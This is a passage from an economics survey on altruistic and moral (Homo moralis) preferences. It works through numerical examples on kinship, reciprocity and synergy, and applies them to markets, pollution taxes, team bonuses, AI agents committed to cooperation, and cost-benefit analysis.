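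A more serious problem is the assumption that one type at a time invades a population of identical people. Alger and colleagues call this perhaps the strongest limitation of the island model. Experiments on groups find that some people favour insiders, some treat everyone alike, and some favour outsiders, and a theory that predicts the same κ for everyone does not account for this variation. Alger suggests that stable mixtures of preferences may be possible, and that research on the brain might narrow down which preferences humans could have had.

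The theorem also requires preferences to be hidden, which is least plausible within families, where assortment is strongest, because siblings watch each other for years. Research on visible preferences has mostly compared only people who maximise a weighted sum of their own and their partner's payoffs. Alger reports that, among such people, a stable weight on the partner's payoff must be above relatedness if each person's effort raises the return to the other's, and below relatedness if it lowers that return. She suggests that evolution may therefore have made families more generous in some regions than in others. For example, Arctic whaling rewards joint effort, while on a farm one person's work may partly replace another's. It is unknown whether such generosity would take the form of a weight on the relative's payoff, because nobody has shown that the result holds for other types of preference.

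When people are in different positions, it is less clear what doing "the same" means. Alger and Weibull treat the position as a matter of chance. Suppose one of two people has $100 and the other $20, each was equally likely to be the rich one, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the wealth. A Homo moralis with κ = ½ asks what rule for giving he would want both of them to follow, and gives $20 when he is rich, leaving $80 and $40. Becker's altruistic father, who put a weight of one half on his children, also left each child with half of what he spent on himself. In the boat, too, assigning the roles of steering and rowing by coin toss raises the average payoff of two people with κ = 1 from 0.75 to 1.5.

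This answer works when luck could have gone either way. It is less convincing for a landlord and a tenant whose families have held those positions for generations. The tenant cannot charge rent, so the landlord learns nothing useful by asking what would happen if the tenant did the same. The theorem does not establish which preferences survive when positions are fixed in advance.

### Larger groups and chosen partners

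Recent work extends the idea beyond pairs. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) uses a version in which a Homo moralis imagines that each other person independently switches to his action with probability κ. Someone with κ = 0.25 who is deciding whether to join 100 others in a common effort therefore reasons as if about 25 of them would copy his choice.

Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, connect Homo moralis with Berge equilibrium, where each player's partners do what is best for that player. They argue that in symmetric social dilemmas, enough assortment leads evolution to select the same cooperation that Berge equilibrium prescribes. With less assortment, the two can differ. In the helping game, both neighbours lend in Berge equilibrium however large c is, whereas Homo moralis stops lending once c exceeds 10κ.

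The assumption that nobody chooses a partner is harder to relax. In its review of earlier research, *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) notes that unselfish preferences can also survive when people influence whom they are matched with. It also describes two models of competition in which preferences can be hidden. In Ed Hopkins's 2014 model, altruistic acts are a costly signal that earns a person better partners. In a 2019 model by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin, preferences evolve together with the ability to deceive others about them.

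Once people choose partners, the index of assortment depends on how they behave and on what others can find out, so it is no longer a fixed number to which κ can adjust. A helper who attracts other helpers is more likely to meet them. But if lending a tool brings better partners next year, a selfish person with some foresight will lend it too. An observer could distinguish him from a Homo moralis only by watching how each acts when no future partner will learn of it.

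## Combining the terms without counting a benefit twice

A cousin who lives in the same village, returns favours and shares a van belongs to all four of Jaffe's groups. If an analyst gives each group its own term and adds the terms, the benefit of lending this cousin one tool can count four times. To avoid this, the analyst has to decide which term each benefit belongs in before estimating any weights.

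### One function for all four groups

One way to fill in Jaffe's unspecified f is to add up the payoffs at every meeting from today onwards, multiplying each by the chance that the meeting takes place:

utility = Σₜ δᵗ × (own payoff + Σⱼ αⱼ × person j's payoff)

Here δ is the chance of another meeting after each one, and t is 0 for today's. The weight on each other person is

αⱼ = base + kin rate × rⱼ + group premium − penalty

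The base is the weight given to an unrelated outsider. The kin rate is 1 for someone who follows Hamilton's rule exactly and was about 0.65 in Levy and Lo's experiment. The premium applies only to insiders, and the penalty only to people who have behaved badly.

Relatives belong in the weight because a lender may help a brother who will never do anything in return, which the lender's own payoffs cannot explain. Favouritism towards group members also belongs there if it remains when nobody can repay it. Reciprocators affect both the lender's own payoff, through the loans they will make in future, and the weight, through their past conduct. Synergistic partners need no term of their own, because the bonus from working together is already in both people's payoffs.

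Jaffe's i becomes the stream of an individual's own payoffs, his a becomes the weight, and the payoffs include his e. Other functions would fit his formula, but this one makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

### Lending repeatedly to a cousin

Suppose the two neighbours in the helping game are first cousins, and each puts a weight of 0.125 on the other's payoff. We can leave out the group premium and the penalty. As before, each lends until the other refuses, then never lends again.

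When both lend, each gets 7 and counts an eighth of the other's 7, which makes 7.875 per meeting. A cousin who refuses today gets 10, minus an eighth of the other's loss of 3, or 9.625, and then nothing at later meetings. Lending is at least as good if

(1 + α)(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b − αc

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (c − αb)/(b − αc) = 1.75/9.625 ≈ 0.18

Self-interested strangers need a chance of 0.30. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) derives the same threshold for altruists in any repeated prisoner's dilemma.

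The weight on a cousin's payoff and the chance of meeting again can together make lending worthwhile when neither is enough alone. Strangers with a 0.2 chance of meeting again refuse, because lending is worth 7/0.8 = 8.75 to them and refusing is worth 10. Cousins who will never meet again also refuse, because an eighth of 10 is less than 3. But cousins with a 0.2 chance of meeting again lend, because they get 7.875/0.8 = 9.84 from lending and 9.625 from refusing.

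The condition is easier to interpret if we pair each loan with the one that comes back at the next meeting:

−c + αb + δ(b − αc) ≥ 0

The loan costs the lender 3, and his cousin's gain is worth 1.25 to him. He has a 0.2 chance of getting a loan in return. That loan would be worth 9.625 to him, because he subtracts an eighth of his cousin's cost of 3 from his own gain of 10. The total is −3 + 1.25 + 0.2 × 9.625 = 0.175, so he lends.

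Whether the concern takes the form of altruism or morality also matters a little here. By Alger and Weibull's formula for moralists, two people with a degree of morality κ of 0.125 need a 0.20 chance of meeting again to cooperate, although in a single meeting an altruist and a Homo moralis would both need a weight of 0.3.

There is evidence that help within families depends on both affection and the prospect of future dealings. In *Imperfect Commitment, Altruism, And The Family*, Foster and Rosenzweig (2001) used three long-running surveys from two countries to study households in rural South Asia, which help each other through bad years but cannot sign binding contracts. Being unable to commit substantially limited this help, even between relatives, but altruism reduced the problem. In the cousins' case, too, a weight of 0.125 lowers the required chance of meeting again but does not remove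 the requirement.

### Adding a bonus or a loss

If each cousin also gets a bonus d when both lend, the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (c − αb − (1 + α)d)/(b − αc)

The bonus is multiplied by 1 + α because each cousin receives d and counts an eighth of the other's d. The table shows the chance of meeting again needed to sustain mutual help. A zero means that two people who expect each other to lend will lend even at their last meeting.

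| Bonus to each if both lend | Strangers | Cousins |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus can be negative if, say, both repairs need the same workbench. Full siblings then do worse than cousins under this rule, even though they give each other's benefits a higher weight, 0.5. With a bonus of −2, a man whose brother lends gets 7.5 by lending and 8.5 by refusing, so he refuses. If his brother refuses, he gets 2 by lending and 0 by refusing, so he lends. Each brother therefore knows that the other will go on lending after a refusal, so threatening to stop lending doesn't deter either of them from refusing.

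Alger and Weibull find such a middle range of altruism in other prisoner's dilemmas. In one of their examples, partners can sustain cooperation if their weight is at most 1/4 or at least 2/3. Between those values they cannot, however likely they are to meet again. Alger and Weibull consider only the rule of refusing for ever. The brothers could instead agree that whoever refuses must do all the lending from then on. He would accept this because lending alone is still worth 2 to him, and the arrangement would work if the chance of meeting again were at least about 0.15. Even so, assuming that a larger weight always makes cooperation easier would give the wrong answer for the brothers.

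### The errors that each overlap invites

Relatives are usually members of the same group. Suppose a villager gives a weight of 0 to unrelated outsiders, 0.10 to unrelated villagers and 0.225 to a cousin in the village. An analyst compares the cousin with an outsider and attributes the whole difference of 0.225 to kinship. She then compares unrelated villagers with outsiders and finds a group premium of 0.10. She adds the two, gets a weight of 0.325 for the cousin, and predicts that the villager will lend him a tool even if they never meet again. The villager refuses, because the cousin's actual weight is below the 0.3 needed to lend the tool. She should have compared the cousin with an unrelated villager, which gives a kinship effect of 0.125, because the difference of 0.225 already includes the group premium.

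Even then, the two effects may not be additive. The villager might care just as much about a cousin who has moved abroad as about one in the village, in which case the group premium doesn't apply to relatives. The researcher can find out only by including cousins from outside the village. She also has to measure relatedness consistently. If families in the village have intermarried for generations, villagers are more closely related to each other than two random people in the country are, and part of what looks like a group premium may be a weight on distant kin.

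Group members are also the people one is most likely to meet again. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) starts from the observation that people tend to interact within their own community. Suppose a man and his partners each put a weight of 0.10 on everyone. By the cousins' formula, he lends if the chance of meeting again is at least 0.21. If that chance is 0.5 for insiders and 0.05 for outsiders, he lends only to insiders, although he has no group preference. An analyst who explained this by a group premium of more than 0.20 would also expect him to favor insiders when hiring.

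Repayments can enter twice when an analyst estimates the weight from everyday behaviour. The cousins who meet again with a chance of 0.2 will exchange favours that bring 10 as long as each costs no more than 3.17. An analyst who saw only these favours and treated each as a single act would infer a weight of 0.317. If she then added δ = 0.2 to the function to account for future meetings, she would expect the cousins to bear costs of up to 4.86, because she would have counted future repayments both as affection and as own payoff.

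With synergy, the easiest mistake is to add the bonus to payoffs that already include it. If each neighbour gains 2 from sharing a van, a selfish neighbour at a last meeting gets 9, including the 2, by lending to someone who lends, and 10 by refusing. An analyst who adds the 2 again as Jaffe's e gets 11 for lending and predicts a loan. She can also mistake synergy for kinship if the people who share vans are cousins. With the van, a cousin who expects a loan will lend even at a last meeting, which looks like a kinship weight above 0.3. He would refuse if the repair needed no timber and therefore no van.

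Biologists deliberately combine several of these benefits in one measure. The stake index s in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* describes how much one individual's fitness changes when another's does. A helper who gives a benefit b at cost c gets sb back, and so gains overall if sb > c. This condition has the same form as the altruist's, αb > c, but the helper may be entirely selfish. According to *Cooperating to show that you care*, such a stake can come from relatedness, marriage ties, long reciprocal partnerships, the advantages of a larger group, or by-products of what the other individual does anyway. An economist who used s as the weight α and then modelled future meetings and synergy separately would count most of these sources twice.

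### Why the effects do not add up in evolution

The cousins' condition can also be written as

b/c ≥ (1 + αδ)/(α + δ)

This has the same form as Van Cleve and Akçay's rule for the spread of helping, except that the weight replaces relatedness r and the chance of meeting again replaces ρ, the chance that a player copies the partner's last action. In their model, each individual inherits a tendency to help or refuse and a tendency to copy, but has no preferences about other people's payoffs. Each pair plays so many rounds that only the long-run share of each outcome matters.

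Adding relatedness (r) and responsiveness (ρ) would give b/c > 1/(r + ρ) as the condition for helping to spread. Van Cleve and Akçay show that this leaves out the cost of responding to relatives. Relatives often share a gene for helping, so each has more help to copy, and copying it costs c. For full siblings who copy each other half the time, helping would spread under the additive rule whenever b exceeds c, but the correct rule requires b to be more than 1.25 times c.

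In pairs, the additive rule always makes cooperation look too easy. In larger groups, it can make cooperation look too hard, because it omits an indirect benefit. An individual's relatives often inherit the same gene for helping, and when third members respond to the relatives' help by helping more, the individual benefits too. In a group of five with r and ρ both at 0.1, helping spreads if it brings each of the others at least 1.13 times its cost. The additive rule, which drops the products of r and ρ, puts this threshold at 1.25. With r and ρ both at 0.5, the threshold is 0.29, and the additive rule makes it too low, at 0.25.

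Jaffe cites Van Cleve and Akçay's review in support of his theory, but the review criticises both the work by David Queller and the formulation by Jeffrey Fletcher and Michael Doebeli that he builds on. Queller's expanded rule adds together the benefits to kin and the benefits that return through a partner's response. Van Cleve and Akçay say this is right only if relatives do not respond to each other. Fletcher and Doebeli treat relatedness and reciprocity as two sources of one quantity, assortment. Van Cleve and Akçay calculate that this leads to the condition b/c > (1 + ρ)/(r + ρ). For first cousins with ρ = 0.2, b would have to exceed 3.69 times c. In the helping game b is 3.33 times c, so helping would fail under this condition, although it spreads under the correct rule. Jaffe's single letter a therefore cannot represent both relatedness and reciprocity without losing information that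 changes the prediction.

Synergy complicates the sum further. If a share p of the population has the tendency to help, the bonus adds the following to the advantage of helping:

d × [p + r(1 − p) + ρ(1 − 2p)(1 − r)/(1 + ρ)²]

The first two terms are the synergism coefficient from Queller's rule. The third comes from copying, and its sign depends on how common helpers are. For first cousins with ρ = 0.2, copying raises the bracket from 0.125 to about 0.25 when helpers are rare, because a refuser sometimes copies a helper, and both then get the bonus. When nearly everyone is a helper, copying lowers the bracket from 1 to 0.88, because the few refusers also get the bonus whenever they copy a helper.

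Copying and synergy together can change which game the partners are playing, so no fixed number of points for synergy could describe every case. Among unrelated partners with ρ = 0.2, the helping game remains a prisoner's dilemma up to a synergy bonus of about 0.97. Between 0.97 and 6 it is a stag hunt, in which helping is better only if enough others help, and above 6 helping is always better. If ρ is 0.4, helping is better without any bonus. But if the bonus is replaced by a loss of between about 0.9 and 3.5 for each partner when both help, each strategy does better than the other when it is rare, and the population ends up with some of each.

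*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* similarly finds that repetition and assortment work together. When games are repeated, a small amount of assortment is enough for selection to favour high levels of cooperation, with people helping on condition that others do.

### Separating the weights in data

To estimate the function, a researcher has to vary its parts independently, although in daily life they tend to vary together.

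| What changes | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cousin or unrelated friend | Group, closeness, chance of meeting again | Kin rate |
| Insider or outsider | Relatedness, expected help, chance of meeting again | Group premium |
| Partner who behaved well or badly | Payoffs, with no later meeting | Penalty |
| Chance of meeting again | Partner and payoffs | Value of future repayment |
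| Giver's name shown or hidden | Partner and payoffs | Rewards that depend on being seen |
| Bonus when both help | b, c and expected help | Response to synergy |

Changing one factor at a time from a single starting point is not enough to show which factors matter, because two factors may change a decision only when they are combined. For example, an experimenter might ask whether strangers who meet only once will give up 3 so that the other gets 10. They refuse. Cousins who meet only once also refuse, and so do strangers with a 0.2 chance of meeting again. The experimenter concludes that neither kinship nor the chance of meeting again matters, but he has not tested cousins who might meet again.

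He would learn more by asking for the highest cost at which people would exchange favours worth 10, as the function predicts here:

| | Single meeting | 0.2 chance of meeting again |
|---|---|---|
| **Strangers** | 0 | 2.00 |
| **Cousins** | 1.25 | 3.17 |

Each change now has a visible effect. The two separate effects add up to 3.25, slightly more than the 3.17 from making both changes together, because of the product term. Detecting a gap that small would take a large sample, but the gap would be much wider for siblings who meet often.

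Leider and colleagues came close to such a design at Harvard by varying the partner, the giver's anonymity and whether giving created value. Their model predicts that the prospect of repayment adds less to a gift when the giver is already generous, because an extra dollar benefits a friend less when the gift is already large. They also found that generous students received more from their friends because those friends tended to be generous to everyone. A researcher therefore has to know how a friend treats strangers before attributing any of the friend's generosity to gratitude.

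Anonymity does not remove every selfish motive either. If two neighbours have a 0.8 chance of meeting again after each meeting, they can expect five meetings, including the next one. If each is worth 7 to a selfish man, he would secretly pay up to 35 to save his neighbour from eviction. His reward is that the loans continue, whether or not his neighbour knows who helped. Barclay (2025) works out how this changes when partners are replaceable, in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*. If there is a 0.9 chance that an equally good neighbour would move in, the man would secretly pay at most 3.5. Visible help usually becomes more worthwhile, since it may attract the replacement.

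An experimenter can separate this stake from a weight on the partner's payoff by varying what the anonymous help does. Barclay reports earlier experiments in which people paid anonymously to keep a cooperative partner in the game but were not particularly willing to pay to raise that partner's earnings. Much of the anonymous help therefore came from an interest in future rounds, and an analyst who treated all of it as altruism would have counted the benefit of those rounds twice in the utility function.

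Field researchers can sometimes vary what others know without hiding anyone's name. *Altruism, Insurance, And Costly Solidarity Commitments* describes an experiment in rural Ghana that gave households random cash payouts every other month for a year, some in private and some in public. A household whose neighbours don't know about its money faces less pressure to share it. The results contradicted two core predictions of models in which self-interested households share only as insurance. They fitted a model that added altruism and social pressure to insurance, and suggested that private windfalls may let people direct their gifts to those who are worse off.

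Mistaken beliefs about relatives' wealth can also help to distinguish altruism from giving under pressure, even when relatedness is the same. In *Asymmetry of Information within Family Networks*, De Weerdt, Genicot and Mesnard (2017) asked members of 712 extended families in Tanzania about their own and each other's possessions. An altruist gives according to how poor he thinks a relative is, while a relative who applies pressure acts on how rich she thinks he is. The data suggested that recipients played an active role, so a kin weight estimated from the size of the gifts alone would partly measure how hard relatives had asked.

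## Predictions for markets, firms and public policy

Someone who cares about her neighbours buys groceries much as a selfish person with the same tastes would, because she is one shopper among thousands and her choice of bread does not change what her neighbours pay or eat. In the helping game, however, her decision to lend a tool changes her neighbour's payoff by 10. Adding other people to the utility function therefore changes an economic prediction only if the choice affects those people or, for Homo moralis, if others making the same choice would affect the chooser.

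### Competitive markets

Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, worked out when people who care about others behave like selfish people in competitive markets. Their condition is separability: how a person ranks goods for her own use must not depend on what others consume or can afford. Her utility then has the form

V(m(own consumption), others' consumption, everyone's budgets)

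and rises with m. Shopping does not change the other two arguments, because she takes prices as given, so she does best by making m as large as possible. A selfish person with the same tastes would do so too. If everyone's preferences are separable, prices and purchases are the same as they would be among selfish people.

The weighted sum from the helping game and Fehr and Schmidt's inequality-averse utility function are both separable, so an economist who sees people shop as if they were selfish can't tell whether they are altruistic, envious or indifferent. The economist can't identify Homo moralis either if the good has no effect on third parties, because he then buys exactly what a selfish person would (Alger and Weibull, 2016, *Morality*).

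The equivalence fails for a man who wants a particular phone only because his friends have it, since his ranking of phones depends on their purchases. It also fails for someone so uncomfortable about being rich that she would rather waste money than spend it on herself. The equivalence also relies on Dufwenberg and colleagues' assumption that firms maximise profit, but small shareholders who envy a large one might vote against doing so if together they hold a majority.

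In *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?*, Heidhues and Riedel (2007) find two further exceptions: uncertainty and public goods. Under uncertainty, for example, a person who hates falling behind may prefer an investment that pays when her neighbours are rich to one that pays when they are poor.

The market may serve people less well if they care about one another, even when their purchases are the same. In an example from Dufwenberg and colleagues, two people have one unit of food each, and a third, who is selfish, has none. The first two each put a weight of 2/3 on the third's payoff. Neither gives anything away, because a unit given to the third person is worth only 2/3 of a unit to the giver. If both gave everything, the third would have 2 units, which would be worth 4/3 to each giver, more than the 1 they gave up. A compulsory tax could therefore make all three better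 off.

### Trade when one side knows more

In a private sale, each side's plan directly affects the other. Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, studies two people who may trade one item. Each decides in advance what price to ask as the seller and the most to pay as the buyer. The roles are then assigned at random, and the two trade if the asking price is no higher than the buyer's limit.

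Suppose the item is worth 4 to the seller and 10 to the buyer. If both people plan to ask for 20 as seller and pay nothing as buyer, no trade takes place, and a selfish person can't gain by changing only his own plan. A Homo moralis can change both his numbers to 7. He loses nothing, because his partner still refuses to trade, but if his partner had the same plan, they would trade and he would gain 3 on average. Any degree of morality between 0 and 1 is therefore enough to break the deadlock. An altruist sees no benefit in changing to 7, because his partner would still refuse. He breaks the deadlock only if the weight α he puts on his partner's gain is above 0.4, since he would then rather give the item away than keep it.

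Now suppose that only the seller knows whether the item is good or bad. A good item is worth 7 to the seller and 10 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth 2 and 4. A selfish buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay 7 only if at least half the items are good. If fewer are good, the owners of good items don't sell, and at most the bad items change hands, as in George Akerlof's account of the market for "lemons".

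If at least half the items are good, selfish people may trade both good and bad items, only bad items, or nothing. For moral traders, with any κ strictly between 0 and 1, trade in both kinds is the only equilibrium in which people choose definite prices. If fewer than half the items are good, moral traders have no such equilibrium, so morality does not solve the lemons problem in its most severe cases.

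With altruism of α = 0.2, the owner of a good item would sell it for 6.25 because the owner also values the buyer's gain, and buyers would pay that price if at least 28% of items were good. But altruists might still trade only bad items unless α were at least 0.7. Altruism therefore makes full trade possible in more cases in this example, but doesn't always guarantee it. Morality guarantees full trade in cases where it was already possible.

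The hardest case is one in which selling a bad item does harm. Suppose a bad item is worth 3 to its owner and 1 to the buyer, while good items are worth 7 and 10 as before. At a price of 7, the owner of a bad item gains 4 by selling it. A Homo moralis weighs this gain against the 2 that the sale would destroy if both people followed his plan. He refuses to sell if 2κ is at least 4(1 − κ), that is, if κ is at least 2/3. The average κ is 0.13 in the laboratory estimates cited in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, so few people would refuse. Altruists can reach an equilibrium in which only good items are sold if α is above 0.44, but when most items are good, there may also be an equilibrium in which even strong altruists sell both kinds.

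The results for morality depend on people choosing a plan for both roles, buyer and seller. A longtime used-car dealer may never consider how he would fare as his own customer, and the model does not show that he would treat buyers any better.

### Goods that pollute

Buying a polluting good harms people who are not party to the sale. The standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* examines whether the tax should be lower if buyers already buy less of the good for moral reasons.

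In a large population, a Homo moralis buys the good if its value to him minus its price exceeds κ times the harm it does. If he knows the government returns the tax revenue to everyone, he first subtracts the tax from the harm, because others would receive that money if they bought the good too. The table shows how much the good must be worth to a person before he buys it, if it costs 10 to produce, does 8 of harm and κ is 0.25. Ideally, people would buy it only if it was worth more than 18 to them.

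| Buyer | No tax | Tax of 6 | Tax of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 | 16 | 18 |
| Moral, unaware that revenue is returned | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| Moral, aware that revenue is returned | 12 | 16.5 | 18 |

The right tax for unaware moral buyers is 6, or (1 − κ) times the harm. For aware moral buyers it is the full 8, the same as for selfish buyers. They still care about others, but the tax revenue each purchase brings other people equals the harm its pollution does them. If only some buyers are aware, the best tax is between 6 and 8, and no single tax is right for both groups. This is a practical problem, since surveys in Canada and Switzerland found that many residents did not know about the carbon-tax rebates they received.

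The best policy also depends on what buyers know about the harm. If unaware moral buyers know only that goods of this type cause an average harm of 8, they hold back even from buying one that causes a harm of 1. The best policy for that good is then a subsidy of 1. With a κ of 0.13, the best tax for buyers who are unaware but fully informed about the harm would be only 13% below the harm.

Alger and Weibull argue that altruists, unlike moralists, behave almost selfishly in very large groups, because one person's choice hardly affects anyone. This depends on how altruists add up small effects. If a purchase does 8 units of harm spread over a million people, each person loses almost nothing, but an altruist who puts a weight of 0.25 on each of them counts a total harm of 2, as the Homo moralis does. Such an altruist also contributes as much as a Homo moralis in Alger and Weibull's public good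 model if α equals κ. Altruists do behave almost selfishly in large groups if they care only about the average stranger's payoff, or ignore effects too small to notice.

A cap on total emissions distinguishes altruists from Homo moralis better than a tax does. Under a binding cap with tradable permits, one person's restraint frees a permit for somebody else, so an altruist who understands the system sees no environmental benefit in holding back. A Homo moralis imagines many people holding back at once. If the cap is no higher than the emissions that the ideal tax would produce, he too buys like a selfish person in at least one equilibrium. If the cap is looser, a sufficiently moral buyer may still hold back, because emissions would fall below the cap if others did the same.

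Third, people may simply feel good about not buying polluting goods, a feeling economists call warm glow. Returning the revenue does not remove that feeling, so a tax of 8 would make such people buy too little even if they knew where the money went.

None of this explains the result of an experiment at Israeli day-care centres, where a small fine for late pickups led parents to collect their children late more often, even after the centres dropped the fine. In the Homo moralis model, a fine can only reduce lateness, so an economist who used the model to set small fines could get the direction of the effect wrong.

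### Pay for teams

An employer who cannot see how hard people work may pay a bonus when the team succeeds. Sarkisian (2017), in *Team Incentives under Moral and Altruistic Preferences*, compares the bonuses that two selfish, altruistic or moral workers need. Each worker chooses whether to make an effort, and the chance of success is p₀, p₁ or p₂ if neither, one or both do.

If both are working and one stops, the chance of success falls from p₂ to p₁. A selfish worker counts only the effect on his own bonus. An altruist also counts a share of his partner's loss. A moral worker gives some weight to what would happen if both stopped, when the chance would fall all the way to p₀. If effort costs each worker c in utility, and θ is the weight α or κ, the smallest bonuses that keep them working, also measured in utility, are:

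- Selfish: c/(p₂ − p₁)
- Altruistic: c/[(1 + θ)(p₂ − p₁)]
- Moral: c/[(p₂ − p₁) + θ(p₁ − p₀)]

The table applies these formulas with c = 1 and θ = 0.5.

| Chance of success if none, one or both work | Selfish | Altruistic | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 80% | 2.50 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 20%, 60%, 80% | 5.00 | 3.33 | 2.50 |

In the first row, the second worker adds more than the first, so their efforts have synergy, and altruists need the smaller bonus. In the second row, the second worker adds less than the first, and moral workers need the smaller bonus. An employer who knows only that workers care about others therefore cannot work out the right bonus.

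Total pay also depends on the least that people will accept to take the job. An altruist may accept lower pay because his partner can't have the job unless he takes it too. A moral worker needs the same average utility from pay as a selfish one. Altruists are therefore cheaper to employ whenever the second worker adds at least as much as the first. Moral workers can be cheaper only if the second worker adds less than the first and the team is likely to succeed when both work. Even then, either their alternative to the job must be worth nothing or their moral concern must be weak.

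In both cases the employer keeps the savings. Sarkisian assumes that the employer knows how much the workers care, but workers who expected to be paid less because they care would have a reason to hide it. The savings are also less secure when there is synergy, because there is then also an equilibrium in which neither worker does anything, even if both are altruists.

### Delegating to an AI that can only cooperate

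*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who let AI agents act for them. Each person chooses between a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, and one that leaves the user free to cooperate or not. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra utility when both sides cooperate. Partners meet at random, and each sees which AI the other uses but not the other's preferences.

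Suppose mutual help in the helping game is worth an extra 5 to conditional cooperators, or 12 in total. Without AI, they help only if they make up at least 60% of the population, because otherwise they are too likely to meet someone selfish. If they make up only 40%, nobody helps and everyone earns 0.

With the AI available, 62.5% of the conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI, and these adopters make up a quarter of the population. Other conditional cooperators can help them without fear of being cheated, so cooperation rises. Selfish people keep the unrestricted AI and take advantage of the same adopters. They earn an average material payoff of 2.5, while conditional cooperators earn about 1.3.

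If preferences spread according to material payoff, selfishness becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators falls from 40% towards 20%, adoption of the moral AI falls to zero, and nobody helps any more. Without the AI, the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%, because they would not have acted on their preference and so would not have lowered their own payoff.

The decline depends on selfish people being able to see and exploit a partner's commitment without making one themselves, and on the partner being unable to leave. If people see each other's AI only 80% of the time, committing is less useful, and the decline stops at 25% instead of 20%. If the moral AI instead lets its user defect 10% of the time, the decline goes slightly further, to about 19%, because the occasional freedom to defect keeps the AI attractive for longer. One standard for communication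 between AI agents already requires them to publish details such as their provider and capabilities, but these details don't certify what the agents will refuse to do.

A right to refuse partners can stop the decline of cooperative preferences. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. Selfish people adopt it because they would otherwise have no partners, and selfish people and conditional cooperators both earn 7. In other equilibria, selfish people still earn more. Conditional cooperators never earn more than selfish people in any equilibrium, so the right to refuse does not make cooperative preferences spread.

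These conditional cooperators gain extra utility only when both sides cooperate, so they are neither altruists nor Homo moralis. Sufficiently altruistic or moral people would help in this game even without the AI. The random meetings also matter, because users of the moral AI would do better if they tended to meet each other.

### Whether to count a child's gain twice

When a government weighs the costs and benefits of a project, it usually adds up what each person would pay for it. This total may count a child's benefit twice, once in what the child would pay and again in what a parent would pay.

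Suppose a swimming course costs 12 and is worth 10 to a selfish daughter. Her father puts a weight of 0.5 on her payoff, so he would pay 5 for her to gain that 10. The course fails a cost-benefit test by 2 if only the daughter's benefit counts. Adding her father's 5 raises the total benefit to 15, so the course passes by 3.

But the father loses under any split of the cost that leaves the daughter no worse off. If he pays 5 and she pays 7, she gains only 3, which is worth 1.5 to him, so he is worse off by 3.5. He would have paid 5 only if she got the full 10, and every dollar she pays reduces the gain he cares about. An analyst who counts his pleasure in her benefit must also count his displeasure at her costs.

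Paul Milgrom argued in 1993 that cost–benefit analysis should leave out people's sympathy for others, because including it counts benefits twice. Bergstrom reached a similar conclusion in 2006 for people who care about each other's overall well-being, showing that under fairly general conditions an efficient choice of public goods must still pass a cost–benefit test that counts only private benefits. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that if extra resources can always be shared so that everyone gains, any outcome that is efficient for people who care about each other is also efficient when judged by each person's own consumption.

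A project that passes the private test may still depend on how its cost is divided. If the course cost 8 and the father paid it all, he would lose 3. If he paid 1 and his daughter paid 7, she would gain 3 and he would gain 0.5.

The analyst should, however, count the father's 5 if he cares specifically about his daughter learning to swim, because that benefit stays the same however much she pays. If he pays 4.5 of the 12 and she pays 7.5, he gains 0.5 and she gains 2.5. To distinguish the two cases, the analyst has to ask the father both what he would pay for the course and whether he would pay as much for her to receive 10 in cash. If he would, he cares about her payoff in general, and his 5 should be left out.

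Counting concern for others can also change how a government divides resources between people. Alger and Weibull describe a parent dividing a cake between a selfish child and an altruistic one. Suppose the altruistic child puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's enjoyment, and an extra bite is worth half as much to a child who has twice as much cake. A parent who maximises the sum of the children's utilities gives the selfish child 60% of the cake, because that child's enjoyment counts 1.5 times in the sum. If a spiteful child with a weight of −0.5 replaces the altruistic one, the spiteful child gets two thirds. Alger and Weibull prefer equal slices, and they are drawn to the economist John Harsanyi's view that welfare should include only each person's own enjoyment.

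*Moral Consumers and the Environment*, which Weibull also co-wrote, instead includes people's moral concern in welfare, because it matters to them when they decide what to buy. If everyone has the same degree of morality, both approaches recommend the same pollution tax. The recommended taxes can differ if some people are more moral than others and do not know that the government returns the revenue.

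## Whether the added terms explain choices better than self-interest

Critics of richer utility functions object that enough extra terms can fit any behaviour. If a man lends his drill to his brother but not his cousin, an analyst can cite relatedness. If he lends it to the cousin instead, the analyst can cite something the brother once did.

The objection is more serious when a function rules out fewer patterns of choice. Suppose people decide whether to give a partner 10 at costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. There are 32 possible patterns of helping and refusing. Self-interest allows only one, refusing every time. A fixed weight between 0 and 1 on the partner's payoff allows six, because anyone who helps at one cost must also help at every lower cost. A function with a separate weight for each cost allows all 32, so no choices could contradict it.

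The economist Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a theory by the share of people whose choices fit it, minus the share of possible patterns it allows. If half of people followed one of the six patterns, the fixed weight would score 0.50 − 0.19 = 0.31. The function that allows everything would score 1 − 1 = 0.

Economists more often penalise a function for each free parameter, which can be misleading. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) simulated data from two theories of choice under risk, each with two parameters. When the data came from the less flexible theory, two standard penalties identified it only 48% of the time, because the more flexible theory could fit the same data. A measure of how wide a range of data each theory can fit identified it 99% of the time.

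Experimenters can also answer the objection by showing that a richer function predicts choices that weren't used to estimate it, and that the same person's estimated weights are similar months later. They have now tried all of these tests.

### Six utility functions in one game

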